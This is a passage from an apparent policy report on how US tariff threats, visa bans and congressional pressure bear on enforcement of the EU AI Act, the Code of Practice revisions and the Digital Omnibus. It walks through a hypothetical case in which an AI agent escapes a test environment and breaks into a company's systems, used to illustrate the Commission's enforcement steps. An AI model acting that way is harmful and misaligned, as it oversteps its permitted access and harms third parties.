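Trump responded the same day by threatening a Section 301 investigation, which could lead to tariffs or other penalties (The Washington Times, 2025). He complained that the fine was taking money that would otherwise go to "American Investments and Jobs" (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). No investigation of the fines followed that autumn.

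### The list of European companies

The next confrontation came after the Commission fined X in December 2025. On 16 December, USTR warned in a social media post that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services". It named European companies that had long sold freely in the United States, which TechInformed lists as Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* cites a person familiar with the plans as saying that the administration was already preparing a Section 301 investigation.

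Mistral was the only company on the list known mainly for developing AI models. USTR did not connect Mistral with the AI Act, and probably chose it as a prominent European technology company. But its inclusion meant that Europe's leading model developer could lose its American customers because of a dispute over platform fines.

A general tariff spreads its cost over thousands of exporters, while restricting the services of a few large companies would give each of them a strong reason to lobby in Brussels. Some of the companies Washington was threatening had already done so, and shared some of its complaints. Mistral had signed the July 2025 letter asking for a two-year pause of the AI Act, and the chief executives of SAP and Siemens had separately called that month for a revision of the EU's AI rules.

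### From the threats to the ratified deal

USTR did not carry out the December threat in the following months. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Greer said he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital regulation. The Korea Times (2026) reported that his office was then conducting Section 301 investigations into all three. The investigations that opened in March concerned overcapacity and forced labour, but they gave him leverage in talks on other subjects.

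The trade deal required legislation to lower EU tariffs. The European Parliament suspended work on the legislation in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on several European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. Parliament approved the deal in June, a month before the next tariff threat, according to Argus Media's *US levels new tariff threat against EU* (2026). The slow process had frustrated the White House.

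The dispute over digital policy continued after ratification. That same month, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Such a tariff would be difficult to apply to one member state because goods move freely within the EU and often contain parts from several countries.

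### The lawmakers' letter and the July fine

Twenty-five House Republicans, including trade subcommittee chair Adrian Smith, wrote to Trump in July 2026, asking him to act if talks did not produce quick results. Foo (2026) reports in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that they warned that the EU's access to the American market "is not guaranteed". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that the request covered both platform laws.

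The lawmakers objected that the Commission might soon apply the Digital Markets Act to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft but not to European and Chinese competitors. They also asked why the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress were not gatekeepers when Amazon was. Both arguments are about discrimination by nationality, and the same claim about AI models would need separate evidence.

On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own search services and preventing app developers from steering customers to offers outside its app store. US Trade Representative Greer said the decision undermined "constructive dialogue" and put stable trade at risk (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). He also said it created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty'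 for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

Trump announced the next day that the United States would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation into the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow. Superville and Binkley (2026) report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that Google told the Associated Press it appreciated the government's engagement. The company did not publicly ask for a tariff.

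ITIF (2026) supported the announcement, arguing that the EU had kept imposing fines because earlier American warnings had not "gotten through". Geraldine Byrne Nason, Ireland's ambassador in Washington, replied that the EU did not discriminate and hoped for a dialogue.

### Whether the July investigation exists

Trump's post did not legally open an investigation. On 27 July, TrendForce noted that USTR would normally still have to publish a notice, define the scope, invite comments and, where appropriate, hold hearings. No such notice was publicly known by early December 2026, more than four months after the announcement.

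In summer 2026, USTR (2026) formally opened an investigation into what it called Germany's persistent underpayment for innovative medicines. It requested consultations with Berlin, asked for comments by 10 August and set a hearing for 22 September. It published no comparable timetable for the EU's technology fines.

The July investigation has no defined scope because no notice has been issued. Trump named fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon, all imposed before the Commission had the power to fine AI developers. A notice limited to such fines would leave out the AI Act, but one covering European digital regulation more broadly could include it. This would be possible even if the Commission had not yet fined any AI developer, because Section 301 covers laws and policies as well as individual penalties.

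USTR has taken such a dispute further with Brazil. In July 2025, it opened a formal investigation that covered digital trade and several other subjects. By November 2026, it had acted against Brazil and was inviting comments on changes to its measures. Investigating the EU would be riskier because the EU is a far bigger trading partner and has a deal with Washington that Washington wanted to keep.

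The administration could save time by reviving the dormant investigation of digital services taxes from Trump's first term, an option Transport Topics mentions. But stretching a tax investigation to cover antitrust fines or AI safety rules would be hard, and a tariff based on it would invite a lawsuit. If USTR opened a new investigation in December 2026 and worked as fast as it did on forced labour, tariffs could follow in April 2027. At the pace of the overcapacity cases, they would arrive in autumn 2027 at the earliest.

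### The tariffs proposed in November 2026

In late November, USTR (2026) found that manufacturing overcapacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened or restricted US commerce. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese ones, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) reports that the tariffs would apply only to some goods. USTR had also investigated Mexico and Norway but did not include them for the time being.

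The proposal concerns factories, not digital rules. Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan are on the same list, so the EU's treatment of American technology companies cannot explain the tariffs as a whole. That treatment could still influence the final terms, because Greer can adjust the rate or the range of products after the comment period and could ask for concessions on digital policy in return. The EU already faced a forced-labour tariff of at least 10%, so the total rate depends on whether USTR adds the new duty to the old one or stays within the deal's 15% ceiling.

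By then, European leaders seemed more willing to risk a dispute. Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) summarises a Politico report of 27 November that they were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, defence procurement and financing for Ukraine. President Emmanuel Macron said France had supported a digital levy since 2018. A digital tax would give Washington much more to retaliate against than any AI investigation, because American companies would pay it every year whether or not they broke a rule.

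The AI Act may face its first direct test if the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stanciuc expects might happen in December or January. USTR could still be deciding on the overcapacity tariffs then.

### Subpoenas and warnings to companies

Washington has also put pressure on American companies that deal with European regulators. In February 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X. He demanded their communications with foreign governments about laws and orders that he regarded as censorship. His committee used company documents in a July 2025 report attacking the Digital Services Act.

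The subpoenas were about online speech, but a similar demand could cover correspondence about AI models. The EU's confidentiality rules do not protect a company's own copies from Congress. A developer that voluntarily tells the AI Office about a failed safety test therefore risks having American politicians publish what it said. That could make companies less candid in the informal dialogues the office prefers.

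Jordan's powers will shrink on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, its House subpoenas lapse, and the Democrats take control of the House and its committees. A Democratic chair could then use subpoenas to question developers about their safety failures, which might help European regulators.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, addressed companies rather than Brussels. On 21 August 2025, the day of the EU-US joint statement, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security, or censored Americans, to satisfy a foreign government. He cited the Digital Services Act and two British laws, but not the AI Act.

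Ferguson's argument relies on the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company promises its customers encrypted messages and then weakens the encryption for everyone because a foreign government asked, it has arguably deceived its American customers. The same reasoning could apply if a developer changed a model worldwide to satisfy the AI Office and did not tell its American users. The argument would be much harder to apply to most of the AI Act's duties, since writing documentation or protecting a model from theft does not harm American consumers.

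A developer facing conflicting demands could satisfy both governments by offering a separate European version of its model, at some expense. A request for documents would create no conflict unless American law forbade the disclosure.

### Visa bans

On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. The best known was Thierry Breton, the French former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The Commission condemned the bans.

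Breton had also been the internal market commissioner when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and he was prominent in the negotiations. However, the department's complaint was about online speech, and the department is not known to have barred anyone for work on the AI Act. Breton had left the Commission more than a year before the ban.

Visa bans need no public hearing and do not raise prices for American consumers, so the administration can use them more easily than tariffs. The threat of a ban might also make AI Office staff hesitate to sign a decision against an American developer. The office needs specialists in testing advanced models, many of whom attend American conferences, collaborate with American researchers or may want to work in California later. But banning serving officials would be a much more serious step than banning a former commissioner and four campaigners, and it might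 strengthen support for enforcement in Europe.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU's main legal tool against such pressure is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses, or threatens to use, measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The law gained much of its political support because China restricted trade with Lithuania in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office there.

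The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states' governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. That decision needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission next tries to resolve the matter through talks. If they fail, it can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or limit intellectual property protection.

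The instrument is more threatening to the United States than ordinary tariffs because it could restrict services, and American companies sell large amounts of software, cloud computing and financial services in Europe. But European businesses depend on many of these products, so the EU would have to choose targets that its own companies could replace. Excluding American bidders from selected public contracts would probably harm Europe less than restricting access to a leading AI model.

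The EU is not known to have used the instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when Macron called for its activation over Trump's threatened Greenland tariffs. Trump withdrew the threat within days, removing the immediate reason to use it. Governments that depend on American military support or sell heavily to the United States have also been reluctant to risk escalation. Because the instrument needs broad agreement among governments, it is of limited use while they disagree about how to treat Washington.

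The legal case depends on the threat. Trump's July post fits the definition fairly well because it paired a tariff threat with a prediction that the EU's penalties would be reversed. The November proposal fits less well, since USTR has presented it as an answer to overcapacity and has not publicly asked the EU to change a digital law. The case would be much clearer if Greer offered a lower rate in exchange for dropping an investigation of OpenAI.

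The instrument could deter threats without the EU using it, but only if Washington believed that enough governments would vote for it. The EU did not start the procedure after the July post, which gives the administration some reason to doubt that they would.

### A fine and a tariff compared

A rough calculation shows why a tariff threat could influence Brussels even when weighed against the AI Act's largest fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be about $12.1 billion, or €11 billion at the late November 2026 rate of $1.10 to the euro. OpenAI's maximum, based on revenue of about $13 billion, would be about €355 million. Amazon's would be higher than Google's because its retail sales count too.

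One extra percentage point of tariff on €530 billion of exports comes to €5.3 billion a year. That would match the largest possible fine on Google in about two years and the largest on OpenAI in less than four weeks. A fine decided in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover, which would raise the maximum considerably for fast-growing developers, but even three times OpenAI's maximum would equal less than three months of the extra tariff.

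Actual fines are also usually far below the maximum. Google's €890 million fine under the Digital Markets Act is about 0.24% of its 2025 turnover, while the law allows up to 10%. If the Commission fined Google the same share of the AI Act's maximum, the fine would be about €270 million. A one-percentage-point tariff would match that amount in 18 or 19 days.

These sums measure different things, however. A fine is a single payment from a company to the EU, so it costs Europe nothing directly. The comparison also leaves out the harm from a cyberattack or other accident that better compliance might prevent. If the Commission weighed only the money, it would have little reason to enforce its rules against companies from any large trading partner.

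American importers, not European exporters, would pay the €5.3 billion in duty, and they would pass part of it on to their customers. If exporters cut their prices enough to absorb a fifth of the duty, they would lose about €1.1 billion a year, plus any sales lost to competitors. The loss would be uneven, since a maker of specialised machines can often keep its price while a food producer with many rivals may have to lower it. The total loss would be smaller if Washington exempted some goods, as it has often done.

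The comparison also assumes that the tariff is certain. Trump has carried out some of his threats against major trading partners and retreated from others, as Bloomberg's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026) notes. If the Commission thought a fine had a one-in-four chance of causing a one-point tariff for a year, the expected duty would be about €1.3 billion, which is more than the maximum fine on OpenAI but less than the one on Google. But Trump has threatened 100% and might impose far more than one point, and European governments may fear a small chance of a severe trade war more than a likely but modest tariff.

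The most important unknown is whether sparing an AI developer would prevent US tariffs. The forced-labour tariffs took effect in July 2026, before the Commission could fine any provider of a general-purpose model. In August, US officials renewed their pressure over the EU's supply-chain laws, although the EU had already narrowed them, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). The US could cite so many other disputes as grounds for a tariff that European exporters could face one even if the Commission spared OpenAI.

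## Whether pressure changed the rules before enforcement began

Before the Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026, two sets of EU rules on AI changed while Washington was objecting to them. The experts drafting the Code of Practice softened parts of it in early 2025, and the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the AI Act's duties in 2026. European companies and governments wanted many of the same changes, so the changes alone do not show that American pressure worked.

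### How the Code of Practice changed

The experts issued drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text followed on 10 July. Trump took office between the second and third drafts. The US Mission sent its letter opposing the code after the third, so the letter could have influenced only the last revision. Vance's Paris speech and the companies' lobbying came early enough to affect the third draft too.

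The third draft was lighter than the second. It dropped performance indicators as a separate element and merged several copyright measures into one, as the British trade association techUK (2025) noted. It encouraged companies to publish their copyright policies but no longer required them to, according to Music Business Worldwide's *EU Code of Practice*. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the draft, criticises it for discouraging developers from sharing their evaluations, when the second draft had encouraged larger companies to share them.

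The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists streamlining, clarifying and simplifying among its aims. STM, an association of academic publishers, called the text "severely weakened" in *EU Code of Practice for AI companies released as a watered-down draft* and said it was not surprised, given the "pressure to de-regulate". STM had wanted stronger copyright protection, and it did not say who had applied the pressure. Technology companies were also dissatisfied. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, some industry bodies still saw "serious issues" with copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments.

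### The lawmakers' warning of March 2025

The change that most alarmed European lawmakers was to the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. The third draft moved threats to democracy and fundamental rights to a list "for potential consideration", and the official summary described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess".

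On 25 March 2025, current and former lawmakers who had helped negotiate the AI Act told Virkkunen in a letter, published in full by Fortune, that narrowing the law through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic". They warned that if certain tests became voluntary, AI providers that adopted "more extreme political positions" could distort European elections.

Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory and one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune he thought there was "pressure coming from the United States". He considered it naive to expect such changes to satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". Benifei knew what the negotiators had intended, but his statement about American influence was an opinion. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was reserving its position until the final draft.

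The drafters had their own reason for the change, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They argued that a developer cannot foresee everything other companies will do with its model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for violations of fundamental rights.

The two-tier list also predates the Trump administration. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, trace it to the second draft of December 2024. They believe this draft already made assessing large-scale discrimination optional, whereas Fortune attributes that step to the third draft. If Torchio and Goodger are right, the retreat on discrimination began after Trump's election but before he took office.

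### From the third draft to the final text

Because the American letter attacked the third draft, the changes made after it are the best test of the letter's influence. Gilbert + Tobin and Torchio and Goodger describe the main ones:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' opt-outs from AI training | "Best efforts" to follow widely used signals | Companies must follow them | Stricter |
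| Pirate websites | Avoid crawling infringing sites | Avoid only "persistently and repeatedly" infringing sites | Looser |
| Open-source models and copyright | No duty to warn users | Documentation must warn users against infringement | Stricter |
| Fundamental rights | On an optional list | Optional list abolished; companies must look for further systemic risks | Stricter |
| Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | Included | Kept, with narrow exceptions | Little change |
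| Adequacy assessments | Included | Removed, though companies must still review their safety framework every year | Looser |

Under the final code, developers must always assess four systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Threats to fundamental rights are not among the four, but developers must also check whether their model poses other systemic risks, which can include such threats. So, after the American letter arrived, the lawmakers recovered part of what they had asked for.

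The last revision gave the companies mixed results, which suggests that the letter was not decisive. It tightened the rule on opt-outs, a subject OpenAI had complained about to the White House, and kept the outside evaluations that industry bodies called burdensome. But the companies won the removal of the adequacy assessments, which industry had lobbied against. Torchio and Goodger also criticise the final text for weaker protection of whistleblowers. They consider the last few months' concessions significant but call the result "an acceptable compromise".

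The companies had more opportunity to shape the text than the US government did. Meta attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version near the end of drafting. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which later helped write the open letter demanding full enforcement.

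Nemitz and Oueslati also explain that companies had leverage because some people in the EU measured the code's success by how many large companies signed it. A company could therefore press for changes by threatening not to sign. Companies would have had this leverage under any American president, since a voluntary code needs signatories. But the administration's hostility probably strengthened the threat, because refusing to sign also became a way to show support for Washington.

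The AI Office made another concession to companies that signed by promising them a more lenient first year, Torchio and Goodger report. The Commission gave up little, since it could not fine anyone before August 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 7 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering softening the AI Act after a backlash from technology companies and the US government. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an unnamed senior EU official told the newspaper Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the Act and other digital laws. A draft would have given companies already using high-risk AI systems a one-year grace period and postponed fines for breaches of the transparency rules until August 2027. The Commission replied that it remained "fully behind the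 AI Act" and had not yet made a formal decision.

The official's remark is the most direct public evidence that Washington played a part in the Omnibus. But "engaging" could mean negotiating the text or merely explaining a plan the Commission had already made.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November. Parliament and Council failed to agree in April 2026 and reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. They differ from the proposal in several ways:

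| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, due August 2026 | New date dependent on when standards and guidance were ready | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products, due August 2027 | New date dependent on when standards and guidance were ready | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six months' grace | Four months' grace, to 2 December 2026 |
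| Public registration of systems exempted from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept in simpler form |
| AI Office supervision of AI systems | Expanded | Expanded, with exceptions |
| Duties and enforcement dates for general-purpose models | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The high-risk rules were delayed by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems in products. The rules for general-purpose models, which concern American developers most directly, were not delayed. When the Council approved the law, ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office's enforcement role remained on track.

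The Omnibus even gave the Commission more power over these developers. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would cover ChatGPT as well as the model behind it. The office can inspect premises and recover its costs from companies that break the rules, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). American companies may still prefer this to supervision by up to 27 national authorities.

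One less noticed amendment did weaken the Commission's position on general-purpose models by removing its power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a binding Commission decision. Nemitz and Oueslati had seen that power as a way to make the code the official measure of compliance even if the large companies refused to sign. The official reason for the change, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The change suits Meta, but neither Meta nor the US government is publicly known to have asked for it.

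Parliament and Council also reversed or reduced some of the Commission's concessions. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, lobby groups whose members include large technology companies, had asked the EU to drop the registration requirement for exempted systems. The Commission proposed dropping it, but Parliament and Council kept it. They also shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content, one of the few delays that would have directly helped the makers of chatbots and image generators.

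Some experts think the Omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act too demanding, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", and says they mostly gave Brussels more time.

### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. Companies were supposed to use these standards to show that a high-risk system was accurate, secure and properly documented. Several member states had also not set up authorities to supervise compliance. According to the amending law, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

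This explanation also fits the fact that the high-risk rules were delayed and the rules for general-purpose models were not. General-purpose models had no harmonised standards either, but their providers could use the Code of Practice, and the AI Office would supervise them instead of 27 national authorities. If American pressure had been the main cause, the rules for models would have been a more obvious target. However, the Commission may have delayed the high-risk rules because that concession was easier to defend in Europe.

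The wider campaign for simplification began before Trump returned to office, so it is unlikely to have started as a response to his administration. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report in September 2024 that warned of Europe's declining competitiveness and criticised its regulatory burden. EU leaders called for action on the report that October. On 8 November, three days after the American election, they asked for a "simplification revolution", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Omnibus.

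Several governments later asked for more time on the AI Act. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, reported in summer 2025 that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first EU leader to call for a formal pause. He called the rules "confusing" without common standards. A Czech deputy minister said companies needed more time, while Spain's digital minister supported streamlining but spoke of "synchronizing our clocks" rather than stopping them. The European companies that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 asked for a two-year delay.

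Other observers put more weight on US pressure. Thierry Breton, the former commissioner whom the State Department later barred from the United States, wrote that "no one is fooled" about the "transatlantic origin" of the proposals, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans and Europe Agree*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) concludes that a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and technology companies had "clearly paid off". *U.S. Companies Face EU AI Act's Possible August 2026 Compliance Deadline* (Pregasen, 2026), a law firm's guide for American businesses, repeats without attribution the view that such pressure was partly responsible.

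The Commission's apparent change of mind in 2025 seems at first to support the view that US pressure changed the rules. In July a spokesperson told the European companies that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. The Commission then concluded its trade deal with Washington, and in November it proposed a delay.

But officials had been considering a delay before the deal. MLex reported in May 2025 that the Commission was looking at a pause, and Torchio and Goodger write that it had considered a pause only if problems arose with the standards. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said before the August 2025 deadline that it would stand. She added that officials were preparing a package so that later deadlines would not "bury companies" in red tape. The July denial was therefore too sweeping, and the November proposal followed a plan already under way.

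Late standards and missing authorities are enough to explain why there was a delay. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to propose one, or to make it longer, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

### Evidence that could tell the causes apart

Timing alone is weak evidence because the trade talks, the companies' letters and the problems with standards all overlapped. The evidence would be stronger if internal drafts showed that a provision changed shortly after an American official requested the change, and before any European government or company had requested it. The most useful documents would be the Commission's dated drafts of the Omnibus and its minutes of meetings with the US Mission and the US Trade Representative's office.

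Such records can help show who had access. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) compared meeting records with companies' lobbying positions for an earlier Omnibus package, on sustainability reporting and due diligence. It found that the closed-door consultations over-represented large companies and those linked to US interests. However, participants in a meeting do not necessarily get what they ask for.

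Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compare the proposed articles with lobby papers. On the delay to the AI Act, they quote the technology lobby group CCIA, which asked for at least 12 months between the publication of guidance or standards and the start of the rules. DigitalEurope asked for a similar gap for high-risk systems, and Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement. The two organisations quote no American official on the delay. Many European companies and governments also asked for it, so the request cannot show who had the most influence.

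The same comparison is more informative where interests differ. On automated decisions under EU data protection law, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves conclude that insurers seem to have been decisive, rather than technology companies. For the AI Act, the equivalent would be a concession that only Washington or the American developers wanted, such as an exemption for models that the US government had tested, which Google's 2025 proposal implied, or a delay to the AI Office's power to examine source code. The adopted law contains neither of these.

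Some of its concessions mainly benefit European companies. It largely moves AI in machinery out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law, which matters a great deal to European manufacturers but very little to OpenAI. It also extends relief for small businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Google and Microsoft are far too large to qualify. These provisions show that European interests influenced the law, although American pressure could still have contributed to the delay that both sides wanted.

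Comparing the AI Act with other laws would also help show whether American pressure mattered. By June 2026 the Commission had proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects including agriculture, defence and food safety. If it postponed or loosened rules of little interest to Washington as much as it did the AI Act, American pressure would add little to the explanation. If it postponed or loosened digital rules much more than the rest, and neither standards nor missing authorities explained the difference, the case for American influence would be stronger.

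### The forecast that the model rules would slip

CEPA's article of summer 2025 also forecast, as its "most probable scenario", that the duties for general-purpose models due that August and the high-risk rules due in August 2026 would both be delayed by 12 to 24 months. The eventual delays to the high-risk rules fell within that range, but the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time.

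The first half of the forecast was unlikely from the start because CEPA published it about a month before the duties were due to apply, and only Parliament and the Council could change the date. They later spent eight months on the Omnibus.

The Omnibus gave legislators a second and much better opportunity to delay enforcement against model developers, since they were already amending the Act. The US administration had listed the Act as a trade barrier, but legislators did not change the enforcement dates for those developers. This is evidence that American pressure did not control the timetable for models, and stronger evidence than the failed forecast.

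The punctual start does not show that the pressure had no effect. CEPA based its forecast largely on European problems, such as unfinished standards and missing national authorities, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence about Washington's influence. Pressure can also change what a rule requires without changing when it applies. A company that had obtained a lighter Code of Practice had less reason to fight for a later date, and the punctual start may partly reflect concessions the drafters had already made.

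## How pressure could affect decisions to evaluate, order changes or fine

Parliament and the Council did not change the enforcement dates for general-purpose models, but those dates determine only when the European Commission may act. The Commission still has to decide in each case whether to act, how far to go and how fast. The AI Act uses the word "may" for almost all of these choices. The procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026 give companies several safeguards but set no deadline for opening or finishing a case.

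### Who decides at each step

The Act gives some powers to the AI Office and others to "the Commission", while the procedural rules refer only to the Commission. Neither specifies who inside the Commission makes the decisions, so this has to be inferred from how the Commission generally works.

The 27 commissioners are collectively responsible for its decisions. They can decide by majority, which takes 14 votes, but they usually look for consensus. They can also authorise one commissioner to take routine decisions, and that commissioner may leave some of them to senior officials. In competition law, the EU Court of Justice accepted in *AKZO Chemie* (1986) that a single commissioner could order an inspection of a company. In *Commission v BASF* (1994) it held that the commissioners must together adopt a decision that finds a breach and imposes a fine, including its reasoning. If the same approach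 applies to the AI Act, the steps look roughly like this:

| Step | Who probably decides | What the law leaves open | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | AI Office staff | Which companies to ask, what to ask and by when | A stated purpose and legal basis |
| Structured dialogue | AI Office staff | Whether to hold one and how long it lasts | Very little |
| Evaluation | AI Office managers; perhaps the commissioner for the access decision | Which model, how deep, and who tests it | Consultation of the AI Board; grounds set by the Act |
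| Opening proceedings | The commissioner, probably after consulting the president | Whether and when | Very little |
| Binding commitments | The commissioner or all commissioners | Whether the company's offer is good enough | A formal decision with reasons |
| Measures | The commissioner for minor ones, all commissioners for a recall | Which measure to request | Necessity; court review |
| Fine | All commissioners | Whether to fine, and how much | A hearing, written reasons, a maximum and court review |

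Political pressure can influence any of these decisions. The AI Office belongs to a Commission department that answers to Virkkunen, who also represents the EU in AI diplomacy. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but weighing a threatened tariff does not count as taking instructions. When a decision involves more commissioners, more of them are responsible for areas that a trade dispute could damage. For example, a fine on an American developer would come before the commissioners for trade, industry and agriculture as well as Virkkunen.

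### One case from the first question to the fine

Suppose the US government has just threatened new tariffs over EU digital rules. An American developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion then tells the AI Office that one of its AI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of a software company in Lyon.

AI Office staff would first choose between a formal request and more informal talks. Staff must state a request's purpose, but nobody has to explain why a company did not receive one, so this is the easiest point at which to spare a developer. It is also one of the least harmful, because the office can still send a request later.

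The scientific panel offers some protection against such an omission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and can lead to information requests, evaluations and measures. The panel can also seek information itself if a third of its members, or 20 people, approve. The European Commission appoints the experts in a personal capacity, with at most three nationals of any country, and most work in academia, so a tariff on German cars gives them little reason to keep quiet. But the AI Office does not have to follow an alert, and the Commission decides whether to renew the experts' 24-month terms.

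The office could then invite the developer to a structured dialogue, the Act's term for talks that may precede a request, an evaluation or an order. The law sets no limit on how long these talks can last. Under the procedural rules, the invitation restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, so the Commission can hold a long dialogue without losing its right to fine the developer. This protects the case if the developer stalls, but it also makes it easier for the Commission to put off a decision.

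If the developer's answers were insufficient, or if the office wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The Board includes the countries whose exporters have the most to lose, but it cannot veto an evaluation. The Board expects to hold its next regular meeting in early March 2027, according to Uuk, so an earlier evaluation would need a separate consultation.

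How deeply the Commission evaluates a model matters as much as whether it does so at all. It may demand access to the model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can see. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. But it could instead settle for the programming interface that paying customers use. The Commission could publicly describe either approach as an evaluation, but only the deeper one would let the testers see, for instance, how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.

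Opening proceedings is the most conspicuous step before a fine. The Commission can investigate without opening them, so it can delay the announcement while the technical work continues. Once proceedings are open, the Commission needs a formal decision to drop them, and if a downstream company's complaint started the case, it must first hear that company's views. A commissioner who fears a dispute would therefore find it easier to avoid opening a case than to drop it later.

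The developer might offer commitments during a dialogue, for example to disconnect its test computers from the internet and let outside experts check them. If the model carries systemic risk, the Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer would then avoid a fine and a finding that it broke the law. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

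Without such an agreement, the Commission could request measures ranging from better documentation to a recall, and impose a fine. The Act requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the company has made. In competition cases, published guidelines use the company's sales of the products concerned as the starting point for calculating the fine, but the procedural rules for AI models contain no comparable formula. The maximum fine in this example would be €600 million, and the Commission could probably give a credible justification for either €30 million or €300 million.

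### The forms that yielding could take

Openly refusing to enforce the Act against American companies would be the most damaging way for the EU to give in. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament would attack the decision, European developers could complain of unequal treatment, and the US government would learn that threats work. A delay, a narrower investigation, a settlement or a low fine can give the company much of the same benefit, and officials can offer a respectable reason for each.

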